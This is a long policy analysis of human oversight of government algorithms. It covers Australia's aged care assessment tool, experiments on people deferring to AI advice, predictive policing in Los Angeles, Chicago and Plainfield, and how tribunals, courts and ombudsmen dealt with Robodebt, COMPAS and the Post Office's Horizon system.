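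The department also cites the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trial and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data for the department, was also cautious. Assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales in fewer than 3 percent of the trial assessments, probably because few participants met the criteria for them. They had also used the cognitive tests very little in the first half of the trial. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It stated that it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and its opinion gave significant weight to the possibility that a person would still make the final decision.

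An invented example helps to test the argument about limited money. If assessors disputed 5 percent of 200,000 results a year and a second assessor spent two hours on each dispute, the checking would take about 11 full-time staff. If every dispute succeeded and added $10,000 to a person's yearly funding, the programme would cost another $100 million a year. These numbers suggest that the main expense of an override would be the extra care rather than the reviewers' time. The Inspector-General of Aged Care similarly argues that many of the programme's features also operate as ways to ration care and limit spending. Even if a government has to ration care, it could set a budget for exceptions and let clinicians decide who needs them most.

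#### Changes since the launch

In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. It has also added an escalation process for complex cases and a way to edit answers after an assessment, but the algorithm still decides the class. Editing helps when an assessor has made a mistake, though an expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised it as inefficient. It could also tempt an assessor who thinks the class is wrong to change truthful answers until the tool gives a better class, which would spoil the data the department uses to improve the tool.

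Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee made a similar demand in an interim report in November. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, has introduced a bill that would restore the override and give people assessed since the launch a right to reassessment. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says that the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the lower house.

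The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding classes and priority, and should publish the results in the first half of 2027. The independent review could answer the question Anderson left open if it has experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then compares their assessments with those results. It will also need to test whether outsiders can reproduce a result from the information the department published about the algorithm on 6 October.

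Until then, assessors may get the blame for results they cannot correct. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of blaming assessors when the tool gives an inappropriate answer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the responsibility for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

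### Experiments on people checking AI advice

Giving reviewers more power does not guarantee that they will use it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a dubious tool, promise that a human will make the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

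Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the tool. Under such a rule, Australia's health department would have had to test assessors and algorithm together instead of relying on a trial of the questions.

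Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates from résumés with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little evidence for rejecting the AI's advice. But a biased recommendation is also hardest for a real recruiter to notice when candidates are equally qualified.

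Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment published in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory system. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

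Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate mistakes in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations they saw contained deliberate mistakes, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The sample is small, but the doctors were qualified, trained and free to ignore the advice.

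*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved the results but did not remove the effect. On these figures, people gain overall if the assistant is right more than about three-eighths of the time, but they still do worse than they would alone when it is wrong.

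The design of the review can make matters worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong, much as an official might have to justify an override in writing. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark the errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

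Not every experiment finds that people defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants gave no more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to resist bad advice, though it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

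### Call workers in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from real decisions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have also seen a risk score from 1 to 20. A statistical model calculates the score from county records to estimate how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to override them.

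For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers, who did not know about the fault, saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers took the tool into account, since their decisions changed after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

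The study shows that the workers were responding to something other than the score they were shown. It does not prove that their decisions were right, because nobody can observe what an investigation would have found in the families whose reports the county dismissed. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found another benefit when they compared the workers' decisions in the same county with what the algorithm would have done alone. The gap between the rates of investigation for Black and white children was 9 percent under the workers and would have been 20 percent under the algorithm.

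They did better than the people in the experiments because they had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the model's input, and could look up much of the same county data themselves. They also made these decisions every day and had done so before the tool was introduced, so they had their own idea of what a dangerous case looked like. The résumé screeners had no such experience and no independent evidence. The doctors had expertise, but they could not examine the patients in the written cases.

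| | Dutch benefits officials | Australian aged care assessors | Allegheny call workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the result | None | Little about how answers become a class | A score, plus access to much of the data behind it |
| Evidence of their own | The parent's paperwork | An interview, by phone or in person | The caller's account and county records |
| Power to change the result | Could not make a repayment proportionate | None over the ongoing home support class | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest scores |

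Australia's aged care assessors resemble the Allegheny workers in most ways that should matter. They are trained, and they collect evidence that the algorithm ignores. Banning them from overriding it therefore does more harm than banning a reviewer who sees only a score, such as a judge who gets a defendant's risk rating without the underlying file. Letting the assessors override the algorithm would probably help, but letting the Dutch officials do so without explaining the scores to them might have changed very little.

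A compromise would be to have assessors record every case in which they disagree with the algorithm, even though its decision stands. The department would then learn which kinds of patient the tool tends to misjudge, which individual corrections can't show on their own. Allegheny's workers avoided following many of the bad scores without discovering that the software was miscalculating them, and measuring the fault required comparing scores across thousands of calls.

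## Predictive policing and the failure to measure results

Crime forecasts also have to be checked across thousands of cases, but for years police departments hardly did this. An officer who finds a street quiet after the software marked it as risky cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol car deterred a thief.

Predictive policing uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Place-based systems mark small areas on a map for officers to patrol. Person-based systems score individuals so that officers can watch, warn or help them. The methods range from adding up points to machine learning.

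### From crime records to a patrol or a visit

The best-known place-based software came from PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. It worked in four steps.

1. The police recorded the type, time and address of each reported crime.
2. The software divided the area into squares about 150 metres wide and estimated the current crime rate in each.
3. Before a shift, officers received a map of the highest-ranked squares.
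4. They visited those squares when they were not answering calls. The department logged the time they spent there, which police call "dosage".

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the crime rate in a square at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate, μ, reflects the square's crime over the past year. The sum raises the rate for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, because burglars often return to the same area. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2. A burglary triples the rate to 0.03, and five days later the rate has fallen to about 0.017. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks.

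Person-based systems can be much simpler. Under the Los Angeles programme LASER, analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, a handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers, and officers could then send them letters, knock on their doors or check that they were obeying their parole conditions.

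### When patrols generate their own evidence

Software trained on police records can send officers back to places mainly because officers were there before. In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal crime, but district A starts with 55 recorded offences and district B with 45. The police have ten patrols a day, and each records one offence, such as drug possession, that nobody would otherwise have reported. The table shows the totals after ten days under different rules.

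| Rule | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 155 | 45 | 78% |
| Patrols are split in proportion to records | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| All patrols go to the district with more records, but the software counts only new offences that residents report (20 a day in each district) | 255 | 245 | 51% |

Under the first rule, A looks more and more dangerous although crime there is no higher. Splitting the patrols stops the gap from growing but never corrects it. Counting only residents' reports shrinks the gap over time. If the software counted both kinds of record, A's share would reach 59 percent after ten days and level off at 60 percent.

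A runaway feedback loop can develop only if the software learns from offences that officers find themselves and concentrates patrols in the places with the most recorded offences. The loop is weaker when patrols deter crime, because there are then fewer offences to record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving less weight to offences found in heavily patrolled places.

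In Los Angeles, PredPol forecast only vehicle theft and theft or burglary from vehicles, which owners often report themselves, so the risk of a feedback loop was fairly small. The risk was greater with LASER, because a police contact could add a point to a person's score, and a high score prompted officers to make contact. The department said that only contacts connected with a gun counted, which would limit the effect, but none of its documents defined the term.

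Forecasts can also affect groups unequally without a feedback loop. The Markup found in 2021 that, across 38 jurisdictions, PredPol's software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. A study of the Los Angeles trial found no significant change in the proportion of arrestees from minority groups when officers used the software. But the study compared the software with maps drawn by police analysts, so both could have shared a bias in the underlying records.

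### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police began using both programmes in 2011. A research company, Justice & Security Strategies, helped to design LASER and also evaluated it, receiving about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 spent. The company credited LASER with cutting homicides in the Newton area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. LASER then spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas, but the police commission's inspector general knew of no later study.

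Outside pressure prompted the wider review. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, asked the inspector general in May 2018 to examine the department's predictive policing. The civilian commission that oversees the police ordered a review that August.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows that the department could have learned little from its own data. LASER's database contained 637 people, of whom 112 had no points. Some areas ignored the points and chose people on officers' recommendations. Among those with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one recorded arrest for violent crime. Officers failed to find people on the list in about 70 percent of their attempts.

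The records of patrol time were also unreliable. About half of the hours logged in LASER's target zones came from empty parked police cars, and three zones included police buildings. For PredPol, the department's two tracking systems recorded very different totals. In the Devonshire area, one recorded 3,877 hours in 2018 and the other 901, while in Harbor the figures were 9 and 373. About 74 percent of PredPol visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute.

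Violent crime fell by 5 percent in LASER zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4 percent elsewhere in the same areas. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures because many other things affect crime. The department ended LASER in 2019. It ended PredPol in 2020, and the police chief cited budget constraints during the pandemic.

### Chicago

Chicago had an outside evaluator from the start. With federal grants that eventually totalled $3.8 million, the police hired a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology to predict who would shoot someone or be shot, and hired the research institute RAND to evaluate the results. The first version of the Strategic Subject List, in March 2013, named 426 people. For each person, its model counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with them or with someone they had been arrested with.

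Assigning people to the list at random would have given the clearest test, but the Chicago police refused to do it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) instead compared people on the list with similar people who had arrest records but were not on it. Being listed did not make people less likely to be shot or killed. Of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year, three were on the list.

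People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on only nine arrests of listed people. Police told the researchers they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. Someone listed as a possible victim could therefore come under suspicion.

Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names, and most told officers only to make contact. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at command meetings, nobody mentioned the list, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

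When RAND published its evaluation, the police replied that they were already using version 5. The developers said that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be 116 people, a big improvement on the pilot, but the figure does not measure whether police visits prevented any shootings. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

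By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. The police had not updated the scores since August 2016, and did not replace them until January 2019. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a non-violent offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not. One district commander thought about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but according to the department's data, 16 percent were gang members.

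The department also lacked control of the system. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, although the sheriff's office had access and prosecutors sometimes received them. In August 2019 the police still did not have a copy of the model, so they could not have kept it running without the university. They ended the programme that November.

### Plainfield, New Jersey

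Plainfield, a city of about 54,000, paid PredPol $20,500 for the first year of service. It was journalists who measured the accuracy of the predictions. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares crime reports from February to December 2018 with 23,631 predictions for places that police had not visited at the predicted time. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

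Those percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made about 80 predictions a day, but the city had only about one reported crime a day of the types it forecast. If each crime could match only one prediction, even software that predicted every crime would have had a success rate of 1.4 percent. A fairer measure is the share of relevant crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup still judged this only slightly better than choosing locations at random.

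The police rarely used the forecasts anyway. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said those visits were coincidental. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Captain David Guarino doubted that the police had used the software often, "if at all". Yet the company's website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the software's prediction boxes.

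Plainfield was the only one of 38 departments to give the journalists enough patrol data for the test. The journalists had found the predictions themselves on an unsecured server. The other departments said they did not have enough patrol data or that it was not public, so outsiders could not check whether the software worked better there.

### Why the trials did not settle the matter

Some controlled trials were more favourable.

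| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and Kent, England, 2011–13 | Software against police analysts | The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime |
| Shreveport, Louisiana, 2012 | Software against ordinary maps of past crime | No significant difference in property crime |
| Philadelphia | Software with different patrols against normal policing | 31 percent less property crime with a dedicated marked car, but not a statistically significant result |

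In one Los Angeles division, the software predicted where crimes would occur more accurately than the analyst did. On days when officers did not use its map, the squares it chose contained 4.7 percent of the targeted crimes. The analyst's squares contained 2.1 percent, and random squares would have contained about 1 percent.

The effect on crime is less certain. On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or an analyst's. Mohler and colleagues estimated that average patrols in the software's squares reduced crime by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. But that estimate compares average patrols with no patrols, and the researchers had not assigned patrol time at random. Officers visited the squares when they were free, and they may have had more free time on days with less crime. That could make patrols look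 useful even if they had no effect on crime.

The trial also did not show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did. For every 1,000 minutes of patrol, the estimates were 0.98 fewer crimes with the software and 0.47 fewer with the analysts' maps. The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and they and three others held its stock. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. A police department deciding whether to buy the software would want an independent replication, although these ties do not make the results wrong.

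According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, the Shreveport trial included only six districts, three with each method, and their monthly crime counts were low and erratic. The institute gives this lack of statistical power as one possible reason for the trial's result, along with poor implementation and a flawed theory.

In Philadelphia, crime did not fall when officers were only told about the predicted areas at roll call, or when a dedicated unmarked car patrolled them. The visible car may therefore have mattered more than the forecast. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's website for rating crime programmes, rates the experiment "No Effects", based on this one study.

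Small effects take a long time to detect. Suppose a police division has 58 targeted crimes a week, as in Los Angeles, and the weekly number varies only by chance. The division would need about 49 weeks with the patrols and 49 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7.4 percent fall. It would need about three and a half years with each method to detect the difference between the software and the analysts, assuming the Los Angeles estimates are right. Plainfield, with eight relevant crimes a week, would need about seven years with the software and seven without just to detect the 7.4 percent fall. Small police departments, like small hospitals, would have to pool their data.

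### Britain and the European Union

Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018, after about five years. A senior officer said the software predicted crime well, but that it was hard to show it had reduced crime. Forecasting nevertheless remains common in Britain. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reports that 32 police forces had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that predict individuals' behaviour. Amnesty wants a ban because the tools rely on records shaped by discriminatory policing. It counted the forces that had used the tools, but not how many had tested them, and the count doesn't measure how well the tools work. In August 2025 the government announced funding for a new crime-prediction map, which it wants in operation by 2030.

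One British oversight body did stop an inaccurate model before police could use it. West Midlands Police led a Home Office-funded project to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. *Wired* reported in 2020 that the developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75 percent for the West Midlands, then found a coding error and corrected the figure to between 14 and 19 percent. The force's independent ethics committee unanimously rejected the model in that form. The committee could see results from a test done before deployment, while Chicago's inspector general had no such test for most versions of the city's list.

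Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts that link the person to a crime. The ban generally does not cover maps of risky places. A list like Chicago's might be illegal if officers relied on the score alone, but a force could argue that its commanders also used their own judgement.

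### Facial recognition and AI-written reports

Facial recognition software compares a photo with a database of faces and returns the faces whose similarity scores pass a threshold. In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported on tests of the software used with Britain's national police database. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

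Police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that they were losing leads. Police leaders reversed the change a month later. They had measured the errors but chose to keep the extra leads. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in tests.

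Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. Under a 2024 settlement, officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, and the police must audit past cases in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The city's civilian police board receives weekly reports on the number of searches and leads, but it cannot identify wrongful arrests from those numbers unless someone also tracks what happened to each lead.

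Report-writing tools are newer. Draft One, from the body camera maker Axon, uses a language model to draft a police report from a camera's audio, which the officer edits and signs. In a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues (2024) found no time savings, the tool's main selling point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which words came from the software.

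### What local overseers can inspect in 2026

Inspectors general and civilian boards can usually read policies and contracts, interview officers and request logs, but they often cannot examine a vendor's model, and they cannot recover records that the police never kept. In Los Angeles, the inspector general requested the bulletins on 101 people selected from LASER's list and received none for 42 of them.

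In New York, a 2020 law called the POST Act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and requires the police inspector general to check that they follow it. The police grouped several technologies under single policies, which made compliance harder to check. In 2025 the city council required the police to give the inspector general an itemised list of the technologies on request.

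Staff also have little time to review algorithms, because they investigate many other matters, such as misconduct. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Public Safety Annual Outlook 2026* (2026) groups possible police projects under operational competence, discipline and constitutional policing, and warns that the office may not undertake all of them.

Better records can make such a review much quicker. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft. An inspector with access to the files could now check a sample as a hospital would check AI-drafted notes, and count the errors that officers missed. Checking 200 reports at an hour each would take one person about six weeks.

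## Why courts, tribunals and ombudsmen correct cases but not systems

People who think an automated decision was wrong can appeal without waiting for an inspector to act, and a tribunal or court can cancel the decision, which most inspectors cannot do. But an appeal concerns only one person's case. In Australia, a tribunal member and the Commonwealth Ombudsman both examined Robodebt within eight months of its full launch, and the government went on raising debts from averaged income for another two and a half years.

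### Where appeals drop out

The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* and Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) explain how people drop out of the five-stage process for appealing an Australian welfare decision. The Council monitors the country's appeal system, and Carney is a law professor who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member.

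1. The person learns of the decision. During Robodebt the department often avoided making the formal decision that opens the way to the tribunal, so people kept arguing with the agency or gave up. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose that they use software for important decisions about people, but not how the software works.
2. The person finds out the reason. Witnesses told the royal commission and parliamentary inquiries that the agency gave too little explanation and sometimes contradicted itself about people's rights.
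3. The person looks for legal help. Welfare applicants have been the least likely of all the tribunal's users to have a lawyer. Without one, few would know that averaging was unlawful or that other people had already won.
4. The agency reviews its own decision, and then the tribunal hears the case. Services Australia aims to finish 70 percent of internal reviews within 49 days, but no law sets a deadline. The tribunal that opened in October 2024 took a median of 14 weeks in its first months. Someone whose case took exactly that long at both stages would wait about five months.
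5. The tribunal gives a remedy. It can cancel or change the debt in front of it, but it cannot order the agency to treat everyone else the same way.

Services Australia does not publish figures on its internal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell where most people give up. Basic Rights Queensland, a legal centre, says these reviews remain slow and inconsistent.

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. At the scheme's peak of 20,000 notices a week, that rate would have produced about ten cases a week nationwide, even if every notice had led to a debt. Different members heard these cases in private, and each saw only a few.

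### Winning against Robodebt while it continued

In March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had sent the department questions about the law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two questions, according to the tribunal's president, Justice Emilios Kyrou (*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, 2024).

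The royal commission counted 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it, a ratio of nearly four to one. Carney counted about 210 rulings against the scheme, perhaps because he included only those that rejected it outright. The department nevertheless treated the disagreement among tribunal members as a reason to continue.

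The Australian government did not appeal against any of the adverse robodebt rulings. Carney said it had usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions, while the first level published none. In May 2018 an adviser recommended against one appeal because it would put income averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

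The department's lawyers had also concluded that the rulings contained no legal error. That is a proper reason not to appeal, but also a reason to follow the rulings in other cases. The department neither appealed nor followed them. In later cases, it also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's decision, although the government's own rules on fair conduct in litigation required this.

Few people in charge saw the pattern. The royal commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts could not be enforced. The department did not label Robodebt cases in its records, so to count them later, staff had to search the files by hand for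 people whose earnings were suspiciously identical every fortnight.

A settlement can also correct one case without correcting the system. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department then cut her debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide. When Deanna Amato sued next, the department dropped most of her debt too, but her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid continued the case by claiming interest on money the department had taken from her tax refund. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring the debt unlawful. Amato needed free lawyers who wanted a ruling for everyone to get that far, since most people would have been happy to get their money back.

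### The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017

An ombudsman can investigate a whole system without an individual appeal, but can usually only recommend changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about Robodebt between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. The office opened an investigation in January and published its report on 10 April.

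The report criticised the online system's usability, transparency and planning, and made eight recommendations. But it also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). That was true only for people who could supply their earnings for each fortnight.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces what the Department of Social Services told the investigators when they asked about the law. The department's in-house lawyers had cast doubt on averaging in 2014. In January 2017 one of them allowed it as a last resort, but warned that she had no details of the data or the period. The department at first sent the investigators only the 2017 advice. When they asked why it had changed its mind, it sent both opinions and said that officials had adjusted the scheme since 2014 to meet the legal concerns.

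The commission found that Serena Wilson, the senior official who cleared that explanation, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

The Ombudsman's office was also short of time. It sent an outline of its report for comment to the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. One official there told colleagues they had a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were under such pressure that they could copy and paste the department's wording. Checking facts with an agency is normal and often prevents mistakes, but an overseer that relies on the agency for both facts and wording has little independence.

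Deception only partly explains the outcome. Carney notes that the royal commission found the ombudsman's office had strong powers it did not use and left its own doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. After the 2017 report, the department resumed the scheme. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The department had improved how it ran the scheme, but the scheme was still unlawful, and the government had to abandon it seven months later.

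### The reforms after the royal commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made ten recommendations about the tribunal and the Ombudsman.

| Recommendation | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 20.1 | Services Australia brings important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention |
| 20.2 | Its lawyers get training on appeals, fair litigation and respect for tribunal decisions |
| 20.3 | The Department of Social Services reports significant decisions to its secretary |
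| 20.4 | The new tribunal publishes first-level welfare decisions that matter for law or policy |
| 20.5 | The government revives the Administrative Review Council, which lost its funding in 2015 |
| 21.1 | Agency heads and staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations |
| 21.2 | The Ombudsman gets a further power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's |
| 21.3 | An agency's legal division oversees its replies to the Ombudsman |
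| 21.4 | The Ombudsman keeps a log of communications with an agency under investigation |
| 21.5 | The Ombudsman can refer questions to the new tribunal |

The government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that it had carried out all five recommendations about the Ombudsman. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must consider. Kyrou believes these powers would probably have exposed Robodebt in March 2017. He concedes that a department could avoid a panel ruling by settling, but the president could still warn ministers.

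The tribunal had finalised 4,358 welfare cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 welfare decisions by the end of July, or about 2 percent. That may be enough if it chose the right ones to publish, but outsiders cannot check because the rest are private.

The first big test involved income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. In August 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled against the way the department had apportioned income in one case, FTXB. Carney credits the department with suspending recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that the department then announced it would review the debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. In December 2024 Kyrou issued the new tribunal's first formal notice of a systemic problem, which concerned apportionment.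 Three months later the Administrative Review Council decided not to hold an inquiry. This time the tribunal noticed the problem and made it public, which is progress, but it still could not make the department adopt its reading of the law.

The tribunal also cannot report a problem that never reaches it. It did not detect the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, which outside lawyers found by chance.

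The same Ombudsman's report examined how four large federal agencies learn from tribunal cases. None had a public policy for doing so, and they made particularly little use of settled cases. Agencies sometimes left the work to fairly junior lawyers. The report recommends a quarterly count of lost and settled cases, which would cost little compared with Robodebt's refunds. The Administrative Review Council is also reviewing the whole welfare appeals process, and in July 2026 it was still discussing how to finalise its report.

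### When the software is the evidence

Income averaging is simple arithmetic, so a tribunal member could see the mistake without knowing anything about computers. Courts find it much harder to assess a secret model or a large accounting system.

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw his risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information used to calculate the scores and because the scores had not determined the outcome.

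The court ordered that future reports carry a warning that, among other things, the method was secret, the scores described groups rather than individuals, and nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads this learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that refusing Northpointe's request to file a brief had been a mistake. The Houston teachers did better against their secret scores a year later because the federal judge thought checking the inputs was not enough if nobody could reproduce the result.

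In England and Wales, the law made faulty software hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had argued that this rule was impractical and that most computer errors were easy to detect. After Parliament repealed the rule, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

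The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, could show shortfalls in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. To rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly, the defendants needed records of the system's faults, which the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for such records before her trial but got only some of them, and she went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

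By suing together, 555 branch managers could pay for lawyers and a computer expert, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Even then, each convicted person had to appeal individually. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions, so Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute that May.

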